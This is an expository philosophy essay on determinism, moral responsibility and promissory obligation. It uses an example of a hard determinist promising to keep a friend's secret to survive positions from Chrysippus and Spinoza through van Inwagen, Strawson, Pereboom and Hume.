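# Determinism, moral responsibility and the weight of a stated commitment

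## Determinism, duty and promises: the terms and the questions

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If it is true, everything a person does follows from conditions that held before her birth, including every promise she makes or breaks. Since antiquity, philosophers have asked whether anyone could then be morally responsible. Could anyone deserve blame, have duties, or take on a new duty by making a promise?

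One example raises all of these issues. Ada is a convinced hard determinist, so she believes that determinism is true and that it rules out free will and deserved blame. Her friend Ben tells her something private, and she promises to keep it secret for a year. Ben knows her views and later starts to worry. His worry involves four questions.

1. If Ada tells someone in the ninth month, would she deserve blame? This is a question about desert.
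2. Ought she to keep silent? This is a question about duty.
3. Did her promise create a duty that she did not have before? Philosophers call such a duty a promissory obligation.
4. How confident should Ben be that she will keep silent? This is a question about credence, the degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that a claim is true.

Each step from no free will to no blame, to no duty, to no reason to believe Ada needs its own argument, because even in ordinary life the answer to one of these four questions may not settle the others. If Ada tells a nurse the secret while coming round from an anaesthetic, she has revealed something she had a duty to keep secret, but hardly anyone would blame her. If the secret is the address where Ben is hiding from a violent brother, anyone who stumbled on it ought to keep quiet, even if they never promised to. If the secret is that Ben plans to poison a colleague,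 Ada ought to tell, whatever she promised. And Ben might be nearly certain that a shy neighbour who has promised him nothing will keep quiet, yet give only a 0.3 probability to a notorious gossip keeping a solemn promise.

Ada's promise is one kind of stated commitment, a declaration of what an agent will do or which values it will act on. How much it should change Ben's credence is a question about evidence. If he acts on his expectation, for example by not warning his family, he relies on her, much as he relies on a lock. He trusts her if he also thinks she owes him her silence.

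Ada's belief in determinism is separate from its truth. If determinism rules out desert, it does so for everyone, including people who have never heard of it. Her belief matters mainly to the fourth question, because what people believe sometimes changes what they do.

### What determinism claims

Carl Hoefer gives a standard definition in *Causal Determinism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The world is deterministic if and only if, given the way things are at some time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. The definition covers the whole world because influences can arrive from very far away. In one of Hoefer's examples, a woman stays outdoors because a bright star has caught her eye. A month earlier, that starlight had not yet reached the solar system, so a full description of the solar system at that time would have left out one of the causes of what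 she did.

Determinism implies that the state of the whole world in 1900, together with the laws of nature, entails whether Ada will tell, whom she will tell, and in which words. Nearer causes sound much less alarming, such as that she likes Ben, enjoys a good story, and has had two glasses of wine. Hoefer observes that causes so close to the agent look more like her reasons for acting than like a threat to her freedom. The worry comes from the remote past, which she had no control over.

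Nobody has shown that the world is deterministic. Some philosophers deny that there are any universal, exceptionless laws of nature, and so hold that determinism is false. But its being false would not settle much. Hoefer imagines a world where a few particles appear without a cause once every thousand years and everything in between follows strict laws. Determinism is false in that world, but a person there would have just as much reason to worry about her freedom. Most of the arguments about Ada are therefore conditional, and concern what would follow about blame, duty and promising if her conduct followed from the distant past in this way.

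Determinism is easy to confuse with predictability. The French mathematician Laplace encouraged the confusion in 1820, when he described an intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and is certain of everything past and future. According to Hoefer, later mathematical work showed that no intelligence inside the world could have enough computing power to predict the future of a world like ours. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, may make even a small part of it impossible to predict for even a short time. Conversely, parts of a world without determinism could be highly predictable. So Ben could not predict what Ada will do just by knowing that determinism is true, and he might still be able to predict it if determinism is false. A friend who has kept every confidence for twenty years is likely to keep the next one whether or not determinism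 is true.

Fatalism, unlike determinism, holds that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, because the gods have willed or foreseen them or because the universe has a built-in purpose. If Ben's secret is fated to come out, it will come out even if Ada keeps quiet all year, perhaps because a letter goes astray. A determinist holds that if the secret gets out through Ada, it gets out because of what she does.

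### The idle argument

People new to determinism often conclude that effort is useless, since what will happen will happen. Cicero reports this ancient inference in *On Fate* as the "idle argument", so called because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. His example is a sick man who wonders whether to call a doctor. With Ada in the sick man's place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Either the past has settled that Ada will keep the secret, or it has settled that she will tell.
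2. In the first case she will keep it whether she tries or not.
3. In the second case she will tell whether she tries or not.
4. So there is no point in trying.

Determinism supports the first line but not the second or third. If the past has settled that Ada will keep the secret, then she will keep it. This does not imply that she would have kept it without trying. Quite likely she would not have, since her trying is one of the causes through which the past brings about her silence.

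Chrysippus, a Stoic who held that fate governs everything, gave essentially this reply. Cicero reports him as answering that "calling in a doctor is just as much fated as recovering". Similarly, if Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it does not follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* puts the point in terms of conditionals. Even if earlier causes have settled that a patient will seek treatment and recover, it can still be true that he would die if he did not seek it. In the same way, a person who accepts a job after thinking it over might well have turned it down without the thinking. Chrysippus did allow that some outcomes arrive whatever we do, and death is the obvious example. But death is inevitable because human beings are mortal, and it would be inevitable even if determinism were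 false.

*Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) accepts that many of the objections this later Aristotelian raised against the Stoics are unconvincing, but argues that one version of the idle argument succeeds. Even if that version succeeds, the simple version fails because "settled" does not imply "whether she tries or not".

Carneades, a sceptic of Plato's Academy, thought the simple version was badly made and replaced it with an argument that is harder to answer. According to Cicero, he reasoned that if antecedent causes bring about everything in one connected web, then nothing is in our power; but something is in our power, so antecedent causes do not bring about everything. This argument does not deny that effort is useful. Even if Ada's trying works, Carneades would still ask whether it was in her power not to try, and the answer depends on what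 "in her power" means.

### Two senses of "can"

Ben had tea at breakfast. Could he have had coffee?

In the strong sense of "can", he could have chosen coffee only if that choice was open to him with the past and the laws of nature held fixed. He had this strong ability to do otherwise if he might have reached for the coffee with everything exactly as it was the moment before he chose, including his thirst, his memory of yesterday's bad coffee and the position of every atom. If determinism is true, nobody ever has this ability.

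In the weak sense, Ben could have had coffee if he would have had it given a slightly different past or slightly different laws of nature. Had he wanted coffee, he would have made some, because there was a jar in the cupboard, he knew how, and nobody was stopping him. Determinism is compatible with this ability. The weak sense also captures a difference that people care about in daily life, because if the cupboard had been empty, Ben could not have had coffee however much he wanted it.

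The simplest account of the weak sense, that a person can do whatever she would do if she chose to, is too broad. A woman with a severe phobia of water might rescue a drowning child if she chose to go in, but her phobia stops her from choosing to, and most of us would not call her able to rescue the child. A defender of the weak sense therefore has the difficult task of saying which differences in the past count.

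Writers on free will do not always say which sense of "could have done otherwise" they mean. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* makes the choice explicit while retelling Harry Frankfurt's thought experiment about a man named Jones, where "he could have done otherwise" can make two different claims. A libertarian reader may stipulate that Jones can choose otherwise given the actual past and laws of nature. A compatibilist reader may instead add whatever facts about Jones's dispositions, or about what he would have done in other circumstances, make the sentence true on her account.

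The choice also matters for duty because of the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that an agent is obliged to do only what it is able to do. Many compatibilists read that "can" in a weak sense, and the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji argues against them, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* piece on his *Obligation and Responsibility*.

### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose Ada tells the secret at a party, sober and knowing exactly what she is doing. Whether she is responsible depends on what "responsible" means, and one meaning is much more demanding than the rest.

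A person deserves blame in the basic sense if they deserve it simply for what they did, apart from any good that the blame does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* describes the grounds for such blame as purely backward-looking, with no appeal to protecting people later, reconciliation or improving the wrongdoer's character. One way to test for basic desert is by imagining a case without those benefits, in which Ben has moved abroad, Ada will never hear another secret, and nobody else will learn what happened. If it would still be fitting for Ada to suffer Ben's resentment, she deserves it in the basic sense.

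Other kinds of responsibility require less. The telling may be attributable to Ada because it came from her own attitudes. She cared more about the laugh than about Ben. She may also be answerable for it, so that Ben can fairly ask for her reasons and she can come to see that they were bad. Ben may also protest so that she does better next time, or he may stop confiding in her. Ada can accept all of this and remain a hard determinist. A sceptic about moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term, denies only the kind that rests on basic desert.

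Many apparent disagreements about responsibility may come from this ambiguity. In *It's (almost) all about desert*, Rudy-Hiller examines five disagreements that David Shoemaker identified among theorists of responsibility, and argues that the most basic one concerns the role of deserved harm. If he is right, two philosophers who disagree about whether Ada is responsible may agree that she owes Ben an explanation, and differ only over whether she deserves to be worse off for what she did.

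### The positions

Hard determinism, Ada's own view, holds that determinism is true and that it rules out free will and deserved blame. In *Whither Morality in a Hard Determinist World?*, Trakakis (2007) defines determinism broadly, as the view that every event has conditions that are together logically sufficient for it. He allows these conditions to be physical causes and laws, genes and environment, or even the decrees and foreknowledge of God.

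Hard incompatibilism holds that we lack the free will needed for deserved blame whether or not determinism is true, because an uncaused event in Ada's brain would give her no more control over what she says than a caused one. Its best-known defender is Derk Pereboom. The *Precis of Derk Perebooms Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes his wider thesis, free will scepticism, as the claim that what we do and the way we are ultimately result from factors beyond our control, so we are never responsible in the basic desert sense.

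Compatibilism is the view that a determined agent can be free and morally responsible. Compatibilists disagree about what freedom involves, but one common requirement is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. If Ada would have stayed quiet had she noticed Ben's sister in the room, that counts towards her having spoken freely.

Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name, is the view that free will exists and requires that some actions are not determined. A libertarian can blame Ada at the party if she could have kept quiet in the strong sense. Libertarians agree with hard determinists that Ada would not be free if her actions were determined, but disagree with them about whether they are.

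These definitions concern freedom and blame but don't settle questions of duty. Vilhauer notes in *Hard Determinism, Humeanism, and Virtue Ethics* that most hard determinists want to keep a reformed morality without moral responsibility. But they typically also hold that determinism leaves us no alternative to what we actually do, which creates a problem for every moral reason expressed as an "ought". Ada may willingly give up blame and then find it hard to say why she ought to keep Ben's secret.

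Her view is a minority one among philosophers. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked philosophers about free will in its latest survey, in 2020. Of the 1,758 who answered the question, 59 percent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 percent libertarianism and 11 percent "no free will"; about 5 percent were undecided. Hard incompatibilists could also choose "no free will", so hard determinists like Ada make up an unknown part of that 11 percent. In the group of departments comparable with the 2009 survey, compatibilism rose from 59 to 63 percent, while libertarianism and "no free will" each fell by a point or two. Only 23 percent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so changes of that size may mean little.

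## Hard determinism: no one deserves blame

Ada's view is much older than its name. The American philosopher William James coined the term "hard determinism" in an 1884 lecture, *The Dilemma of Determinism*, to describe determinists who did not shrink from words like "fatality" and "necessitation". He contrasted it with "soft determinism", roughly what philosophers now call compatibilism, and rejected both. Spinoza, d'Holbach and Godwin had already held the hard view. All three thought that people act from necessity, but they disagreed about what this means for blame, duty and keeping one's word.

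### Spinoza on excuses and compacts

Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, asked a correspondent to imagine a moving stone that becomes able to think. The stone knows that it is trying to keep moving, but not that something pushed it. It would believe that it was completely free and kept moving only because it wanted to. Spinoza thought that human beings make the same mistake, since they are aware of their desires but not of what causes them. A drunk man, for example, is sure that he speaks by his own free decision, but once sober he wishes he had kept quiet.

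A friend had objected that this doctrine would excuse all wickedness. Spinoza replied that wicked men are just as harmful, and just as much to be feared, if they are wicked from necessity. He returned to the objection in Letter 78, to Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society. He allows that a man too weak to govern his desires may be excusable, but denies that the excuse protects him from the consequences. A horse is excusable for being a horse and not a man, but it must still be a horse. Someone who goes mad from a dog bite is also excusable, yet Spinoza says that others rightly suffocate him. On this view, excusing someone settles whether he deserves blame but leaves open what others may do to protect themselves.

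Spinoza writes in his main work, the *Ethics*, that a person of strong character remembers that everything follows from the necessity of the divine nature, and so feels no hatred, anger or indignation toward anyone.

Spinoza's account of promises, in *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), would worry Ben more. Spinoza begins by claiming that an individual has a natural right to do whatever it does by the laws of its nature, because it cannot act otherwise, so big fish eat small fish by natural right. He adds that, by a law of human psychology, people always choose what looks to them like the greater good or the lesser evil, so nobody will keep a promise except in hope of a greater good or from fear of a greater evil. He holds that a compact is valid only while it is useful. If a man sincerely promises to eat nothing for twenty days and then finds that he cannot keep his word without serious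 injury, Spinoza holds that he may break it, and that he would have the same natural right even if he were wrong about the danger.

By "right" Spinoza means little more than power here, so he is not praising people who break their word. He concludes that nobody can rely absolutely on another person's promise "unless there is something behind it", and that anyone who wants a lasting promise should make sure that breaking it would do the promiser more harm than good. A state does this for its citizens through its power to punish. Ben has no such power over Ada, so he would have to look for something else behind her promise, such as her affection for him or her fear of losing her friends.

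Spinoza argues in the *Ethics* that a free man always acts in good faith, even when he could escape death by breaking faith, which seems to contradict the *Treatise*. If reason recommended deceit to one man in that position, it would recommend it to everyone, and people would then have no reason to make honest agreements or live under common laws, which Spinoza thinks absurd. The two passages are more consistent than they first appear, because the free man is guided by reason, and the *Treatise* also grants that everyone would keep their agreements faithfully if reason alone could easily lead them. Greed, ambition, envy and hatred prevent this in most people. The reasonable man and the greedy one both act from necessity, so knowing that Ada's actions are caused doesn't help Ben judge how far he can rely on her. For Spinoza, that depends on which causes move her.

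### D'Holbach on merit and punishment

*The System of Nature* (1770), d'Holbach's defence of materialism, argues that resisting a desire does not prove that a person is free. A very thirsty man comes to a fountain and cannot help wanting to drink, but he holds back when someone tells him that the water is poisoned. The desire to stay alive drew him to the water, and the same desire now keeps him from it. If he is so thirsty that he drinks anyway, thirst was the stronger motive. He deliberates while the two motives sway him by turns, and stops when one prevails.

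This is weaker evidence for determinism than d'Holbach supposed. He judges which motive was stronger by what the man does, so nothing the man could do would count against the theory. But the example shows that changing one's mind on hearing new facts is not evidence of freedom in the strong sense, because a determinist would also expect people to do that.

Opponents of the doctrine said that if all actions are necessary, nobody has merit or demerit and society has no right to punish. D'Holbach redefined the terms. An action has merit if it is useful to other people and demerit if it harms them, and to impute it to someone is only to name him as its author. He compared a judge who sentences a criminal to an architect who puts gutters on a house to stop the rain from undermining the foundations. Society, he argued, may defend itself against harmful people, whatever caused the harm, just as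 a landowner may build a bank against a river.

Nobody has to be fair to rain, so the comparison with gutters gives no reason why a society shouldn't punish an innocent man whenever doing so is useful. D'Holbach did put limits on punishment, partly because he thought that it works by giving people motives. He argued that the law has no right to punish people if society has given them no education, no honest principles or no means of earning a living. He compared punishing a man for crimes that bad institutions produced to building someone a wretched hovel and then punishing him because it lacks the comforts of a mansion. He also thought torture was useless as well as cruel, since it makes spectators pity the criminal and makes other criminals more ferocious. His argument about torture concerns what works, but his complaint about neglected people sounds more like one about fairness, and it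 is hard to see how usefulness alone could support it.

D'Holbach describes the honest man as a machine whose springs suit it to do what others expect of him, and says he would be happy to be such a machine himself. This suggests how he would have understood a promise. On his account, Ada is a good friend if her character leads her to keep secrets, and Ben is right to value her for it. This explains reliance very well. But nobody thinks a good lock owes its owner anything, whereas Ben thinks Ada owes him her silence, so the account explains trust less well.

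D'Holbach also expected his doctrine to make people kinder. Someone who believes that everything happens by necessity will try to correct others without hating them, and will not be vain about his own talents and virtues, because he did not give them to himself.

### Godwin on duty without desert

William Godwin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) describes as the founder of philosophical anarchism, denied that anyone deserves blame in starker terms than either of them. He wrote that the assassin can no more help the murder than the dagger can. But he thought that people can move a man by giving him reasons, which they cannot do with a dagger, so it makes sense to argue with him. This allowed Godwin to keep the idea of duty. In his view, a person's duty is to use her abilities in whatever way does most for the general good, and telling her so may help cause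 her to do it.

Godwin was much less friendly to promises, to which *Political Justice* (1793) devotes a chapter. If keeping Ben's secret is the best thing Ada can do, she ought to keep it whether or not she promised. If telling would be best, because Ben is planning to poison someone, her promise cannot make silence right. The promise seems to add nothing in either case, and it may do harm by leading her to decide in January a question she ought to judge on the facts in September. Godwin did allow that promises raise expectations and that disappointing people is a harm. But Ada would have to weigh that harm against the others, and it would not always outweigh them.

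This reasoning does not depend on determinism. A libertarian who thought that duty always means doing the most good would have the same trouble with promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects Godwin's rejection of many cooperative and rule-governed practices with the importance he attached to private judgment. So Ben cannot infer from Ada's denial of desert that she takes promises lightly, and he would have to ask her what she thinks duty is.

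### The consequence argument

The older writers mostly assumed that an action is not up to the agent if earlier causes make it necessary. Peter van Inwagen tried to prove this in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He argued that if determinism is true, everything we do is a consequence of the distant past and the laws of nature. We have no choice about either, so we have no choice about their consequences, including our own actions.

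Suppose Ada tells Ben's secret in the ninth month. Let P be the statement that she tells it, H a complete description of the world at some moment before people existed, and L a statement of all the laws of nature. Let N(X) mean that X is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. Van Inwagen uses two rules. The first, Alpha, is that N(X) holds if X is necessarily true, as truths of logic are. The second, Beta, is the transfer rule that N(Y) follows from N(X) and N(if X, then Y).

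1. Necessarily, if H and L are both true, then P is true. (This is what determinism implies.)
2. So, necessarily, if H, then if L, then P. (This restates line 1.)
3. N(if H, then if L, then P). (From line 2, by Alpha.)
4. N(H). (Nobody has a choice about how things were before there were people.)
5. N(if L, then P). (From lines 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. N(L). (Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.)
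7. N(P). (From lines 5 and 6, by Beta.)

If the argument works, neither Ada nor anyone else ever had a choice about whether she would tell.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a problem with Beta, though the rule looks safe. If nobody has any choice about whether the sun will burn out, and nobody has any choice about the fact that life on Earth will end if it does, then surely nobody has any choice about whether life on Earth will end. The problem appears in a case where Ada could toss a coin but doesn't. Nobody has a choice about the coin's not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta together then imply that nobody has a choice about the coin's landing neither way. But Ada does have a choice about that, because she could toss it.

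Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the definition of N. On the new definition, nobody has a choice about X only if nobody could have done anything that might have led to X being false. Ada could have tossed the coin, and it might then have landed heads, so it is no longer true that she has no choice about its not landing heads. The main argument seems to survive this change, because it is hard to see what anyone could do that might make the distant past or the laws of nature different.

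David Lewis thought that line 6 was ambiguous. In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) he defended the compatibilist claim that a determined agent could have done otherwise. If Ada had kept quiet, and the distant past had been the same, some actual law of nature would have been broken. Lewis argued that this does not give her miraculous powers, because being able to break a law is different from being able to do something that would have required a law to be broken already. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would have the first ability, because the throw itself would break a law. Ada needs only the second. If she had kept quiet, some tiny event in her brain a moment earlier would have departed from the actual laws, and her silence would have followed in the normal way. She would not have caused that event, because it would have come before her choice.

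If line 6 means that nobody can break a law of nature, Lewis agrees with it, but then the conclusion does not follow. If it means that nobody could do anything that would have required a broken law, the conclusion follows, but a compatibilist has no reason to accept the line.

Lewis's reply blocks the proof, but hard determinists have some reason to remain unhappy with it. Ada's silence would have depended on an earlier event that she had no power to bring about. She could have stayed silent in the weak sense of "can" in which Ben could have had coffee, and Lewis does not show that this kind of ability is enough for her to deserve blame. Van Inwagen's argument also leaves a gap. He is a libertarian, and he concludes only that determinism would take away our choices. To reach Ada's position, we must add that determinism is true and that nobody deserves blame for what they had no choice about.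 Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments are meant to refute the second of these claims.

### Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson argued in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true. He meant a very strong kind of responsibility, the kind that could make it just to punish some people with eternal torment in hell. Applied to Ada, who told the secret at a party, his argument goes like this.

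1. Ada told because of the way she is. She cares more about getting a laugh than about Ben.
2. To be ultimately responsible for telling, she must be ultimately responsible for being that way.
3. To be ultimately responsible for being that way, she must have chosen to be that way, on the basis of values that she already had.
4. To be ultimately responsible for that choice, she must be ultimately responsible for those earlier values. So she must have chosen them too, on the basis of still earlier ones.
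5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices. So Ada is not ultimately responsible for telling.

People do change their characters. But if Ada resolved at twenty to become more discreet and succeeded, her wish to change and the persistence she needed came from the way she already was. Chance would not make her responsible for her character either, since she would not have chosen how it changed her.

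Critics object that Strawson has set an impossible standard. Everyone, including compatibilists, agrees that people do not create themselves from nothing, but the critics see no reason why blame should require it. We do not usually demand that sort of history elsewhere. Ben owns his bicycle because he bought it from a shop. If owning it required that everyone who had ever held the metal, back to the mine and the land under it, had obtained it fairly, probably nobody would own a bicycle. We conclude that ownership requires less. The critics say we should draw the same conclusion about responsibility and reject line 2.

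Strawson would agree that his standard is impossible to meet, since he set out to prove it. But he thinks people still appeal to that standard when they feel that a wrongdoer truly deserves to suffer. The disagreement is therefore about line 2, and the right answer may depend on which kind of responsibility is at issue. The bicycle is a good comparison for whether Ada must answer to Ben for what she did, because she can give her reasons and see that they were bad without having made herself. It is a weaker comparison for basic desert. Society can adopt convenient rules about who owns what, but a convenient rule could hardly make it right for Ada to suffer when her suffering would do nobody any good. Strawson's argument seems to me hardest to resist when it is about basic desert.

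### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom argues by comparison with manipulated people in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), and he later revised the details. In each of his four cases, Plum kills White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. He approves of his desire to kill White, the desire is not irresistible, and he would have held back if his reasons had been different enough.

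1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain by a technology like radio. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that his reasoning would often be selfish, and this leads him to kill White.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist, and this leads him to kill White.
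4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world. Ordinary causes gave him the same way of reasoning, and this leads him to kill White.

Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then finds no difference between each case and the next that could make Plum responsible. He argues that the best explanation of our judgment about the first case is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did, and this is equally true of the fourth. The same reasoning would excuse a machine whose designers had chosen its aims.

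Coates (2007), in *Manipulation and Hard Compatibilism*, reduces arguments of this type to two principles. The first is that a manipulated person is not free or responsible, and the second is that manipulation and determinism do not differ in any way that matters. The first principle is too broad as it stands. A hypnotised man who clucks like a chicken is not responsible for clucking. But suppose a gangster offers a young man $2,500 to commit a murder, knowing he is desperate enough to accept. This is also manipulation, yet most of us would still hold the young man responsible.

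The manipulation argument needs a victim who keeps every capacity that compatibilists require and still seems not to be responsible. If the manipulation destroyed one of those capacities, it would differ from determinism, which leaves them intact, in exactly the way that matters to a compatibilist. This is why Pereboom takes such care to give Plum a normal-looking mind.

Compatibilists can respond by either accepting that Plum is responsible even in the first case or finding a difference that matters somewhere between the first case and the last.

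Coates takes the first way, and illustrates its drawback with a story. A neurosurgeon named Jones puts a chip in Smith's brain. The chip makes Smith want to kill anyone he sees in a green shirt, want that desire to move him to act, and identify with it. On St Patrick's Day, Smith kills everyone in his favourite Irish pub. Many people would excuse Smith as Jones's puppet. Frankfurt would not excuse him, because he thought that people act freely when their desires fit together in this way. He held that Jones may be fully responsible for the killings without Smith being any less responsible. Coates argues that such a conclusion is easier to accept than it first appears.

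Michael McKenna answers Pereboom by going through his cases in the opposite order. The fourth case is an ordinary selfish killer in a world that happens to be deterministic. It is far from obvious that he is not responsible, unless we have already decided that determinism excuses everyone. If no difference between the cases matters, it should not be obvious that the killer in the first case is not responsible either. Pereboom therefore needs us to be more confident in our judgment about the first case than in any judgment about the fourth. Many readers are, but someone who is already confident that ordinary people deserve blame could reasonably conclude that the killer in the first case deserves it too.

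The other way out is to find a relevant difference between the cases. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that an agent is responsible only if his action comes from a process that is his own, which depends partly on the process's history. A chip that Jones installed last week seems to fail this test. It is harder to say the same about the second case, because the neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life, so he had no other way of reasoning for them to displace. Another proposed difference is that other people use or shape Plum in the first three cases but not in the fourth. Pereboom answers by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by accident and has the same effects on Plum's brain. If Plum still does not seem responsible, the presence of a manipulator was not what excused him.

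Coates rejects this second way out. It has the advantage of respecting what most people think about both Smith and ordinary wrongdoers. But its defenders have to explain where in the series responsibility begins, and why, in a way that a small change to the story would not defeat.

### Blame as protest

Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, who set out their shared scepticism in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* (2022), think that even if Ada deserves no blame, Ben may still blame her in the sense of moral protest. When he learns that she has told, he can tell her that what she did was wrong and that he objects to it. His reasons concern the future. He may want her to see what is wrong with how she treats secrets and change it, and he may want them to be friends again. Speaking up can also help him recover his self-respect.

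Ben would have to give up the thought that Ada should feel bad simply because of what she did. That rules out a good deal of ordinary resentment, but not hurt or disappointment. Ada can regret what she did, apologise, and resolve to do better without believing that she deserves to suffer. The conversation might sound much like one between two compatibilists, but it would differ if Ben still wanted her to suffer after she apologised.

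Caruso similarly compares the detention of dangerous criminals to quarantine. Doctors may isolate someone with a deadly infection even though she is not to blame for having it, but they may not restrict her more than safety requires, and they ought to treat her well and try to cure her. Caruso thinks that the same rules should govern the detention of violent offenders, and that society should also deal with causes of crime such as poverty. The idea recalls Spinoza's man with the dog bite, though Caruso shows far more concern for the man. It also faces a version of the objection to d'Holbach's gutters. Quarantine applies to people who have not yet harmed anyone, so the same reasoning might allow the state to lock up a man because a test showed that he was likely to become violent. Defenders of the model reply that such tests make many mistakes and that taking away someone's liberty is a serious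 harm, so preventive detention should have to meet a very high standard. That standard would make it rare but would not rule it out in principle.

Protest is less open to abuse of this sort, because it makes sense only when the person has done something wrong. Ben cannot properly protest to a friend who kept his secret, even if scolding her would improve her. A harder case is a murderer who is about to die and will never change. Believers in basic desert can say he deserves blame anyway. Pereboom and Caruso have to find some other good that protest might do, perhaps for the victim's family, or accept that blaming him has no point.

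Their account also assumes that Ada did wrong when she told. If wrongdoing means failing to do what one ought to have done, Ben can protest only if she ought to have kept quiet. Ishtiyaque Haji argues that determinism would also threaten claims about what people ought to have done. If he is right, a hard determinist has to give up more than desert.

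## Compatibilism: determined agents can be responsible

Compatibilists think Ada gave up desert too soon. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the distant past and the laws of nature determined that she would tell Ben's secret, but they deny that this excuses her. On most compatibilist accounts, her responsibility depends on whether the past produced the act through her own character and judgement or bypassed them.

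### The cylinder

Chrysippus used a moving stone to argue that people are responsible for what they do even if fate directs everything. Some nineteen centuries later, Spinoza used one to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, describing a stone that thought it was free because it did not know that something had pushed it. The Roman writer Gellius records Chrysippus's argument in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation). Critics had objected that if fate directs everything, nobody should be angry with wrongdoers, and the law's penalties are unjust, because criminals do not act voluntarily. Chrysippus replied that someone who pushes a cylindrical stone down a steep slope starts it moving, but it keeps rolling because of its shape. In the same way, fate sets things going, but each person's will and cast of mind settle what she does. He therefore had no patience with guilty people who blamed fate for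 what they had done.

According to Cicero, Chrysippus separated principal causes from auxiliary ones and held that what reaches us from outside is only an auxiliary cause. At the party, a lull in the conversation strikes Ada as a good moment for a story. She cannot help noticing the lull, but she speaks only if she goes along with the thought, and that depends on her character. A more loyal friend who knew the same secret would have kept quiet.

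The problem is that the cylinder did not give itself its shape. According to Gellius, Chrysippus accepted that nature forms some minds well, that others are rough and ignorant, and that people with bad characters are fated to do wrong. If fate gave Ada her character as well as the lull, it supplied both the cylinder's shape and the push. Galen Strawson's regress starts from a similar objection, and Cicero thought Chrysippus never escaped the difficulty.

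Ferreira reads Chrysippus more sympathetically, as changing the standard instead of trying to meet it. On this reading, Ada's telling can be in her power if she is a self-sufficient cause of it, even though she is not its ultimate origin. Ferreira argues that Chrysippus also redefined just punishment as rehabilitation instead of retribution. If so, he defended punishment without defending basic desert, as several later compatibilists did.

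### Laws, advice and blame

John Bramhall, the Bishop of Derry, debated necessity with Thomas Hobbes in front of the Marquis of Newcastle, then wrote out his case in 1645 in a discourse that appears in *The Works of the Most Reverend Father in God, John Bramhall*. He argued that if every action is necessary, laws are unjust because they forbid what people cannot avoid. Advice, praise and blame would also be pointless, and nobody would deserve praise or blame.

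Hobbes answered these charges in *The Questions Concerning Liberty, Necessity, and Chance*. If the law punishes theft with death and strong temptation makes it necessary that a certain man steals, hanging him still deters others, so the law helps make people honest. Advice has a point because deliberation is one of the causes of what a man chooses, which is essentially Chrysippus's answer to the idle argument. To blame an action is to call it bad, and a necessary action can be bad. Hobbes admired an ancient historian's praise of Cato as good because he could not be otherwise.

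The reply about advice seems right. The reply about law shows that punishing the thief is useful, but Bramhall had asked whether it was just. Hobbes answered that the thief's will to break the law makes his act unjust, whatever caused that will. But he also held that the law aims to make the offender and others behave justly in future, not to make the offender suffer for what is past. Bramhall could fairly say that this concedes his point about desert.

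Hobbes's account of freedom was also very simple. He thought that a man is free if he finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) points out that a woman suffering from hallucinations may do what she wants with nothing in her way, yet hardly anyone would say she acts of her own free will. Later compatibilists have tried to explain what she lacks.

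### Blame and character

Hobbes argued that people can still be blamed for necessitated actions. The Scottish philosopher David Hume went further in *Of Liberty and Necessity* (1748), arguing that blame would make no sense without necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* counts his discussion among the most influential statements of compatibilism.

Hume meant less by "necessity" than most people do. He thought that all we ever observe of it, even in stones, is that similar events regularly occur together and that we learn to expect one from the other. Human conduct is regular in the same way. A prisoner being led to the scaffold is as sure that his guards won't release him as he is that the axe will cut. Hume argued that "liberty" can only mean the power to act or not act as we will, which everyone who is not in chains has.

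Hume's argument about blame starts from the fact that actions are soon over while the person remains. We can hold an action against someone later only if something lasting in her produced it, and that must be her character. If actions did not come from character, a man would be as innocent after the most horrible crime as on the day he was born. Hume thought this link to character explained our ordinary excuses. We do not blame people for what they do in ignorance or by accident, because it shows nothing lasting about them. We blame them less for hasty acts than for planned ones, because a quick temper affects what they do only now and then. Repentance removes the blame for a crime if the person really reforms, because the act is no longer evidence of what she is like.

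Hume's claim about repentance is hard to accept without limits. Most people would think that a murderer who sincerely reforms a week after the murder still deserves some blame for it. Acts that are out of character are also a problem for his view, since we might blame a gentle man severely for one act of cruelty. Hume could answer that the man must have had a cruel streak all along. But if every act proves that the person had a matching trait, the claim that blame depends on character rules out very little. The argument also supports less than determinism, because it requires only a dependable connection between character and conduct, and a connection that held 99 times in 100 would do almost as well.

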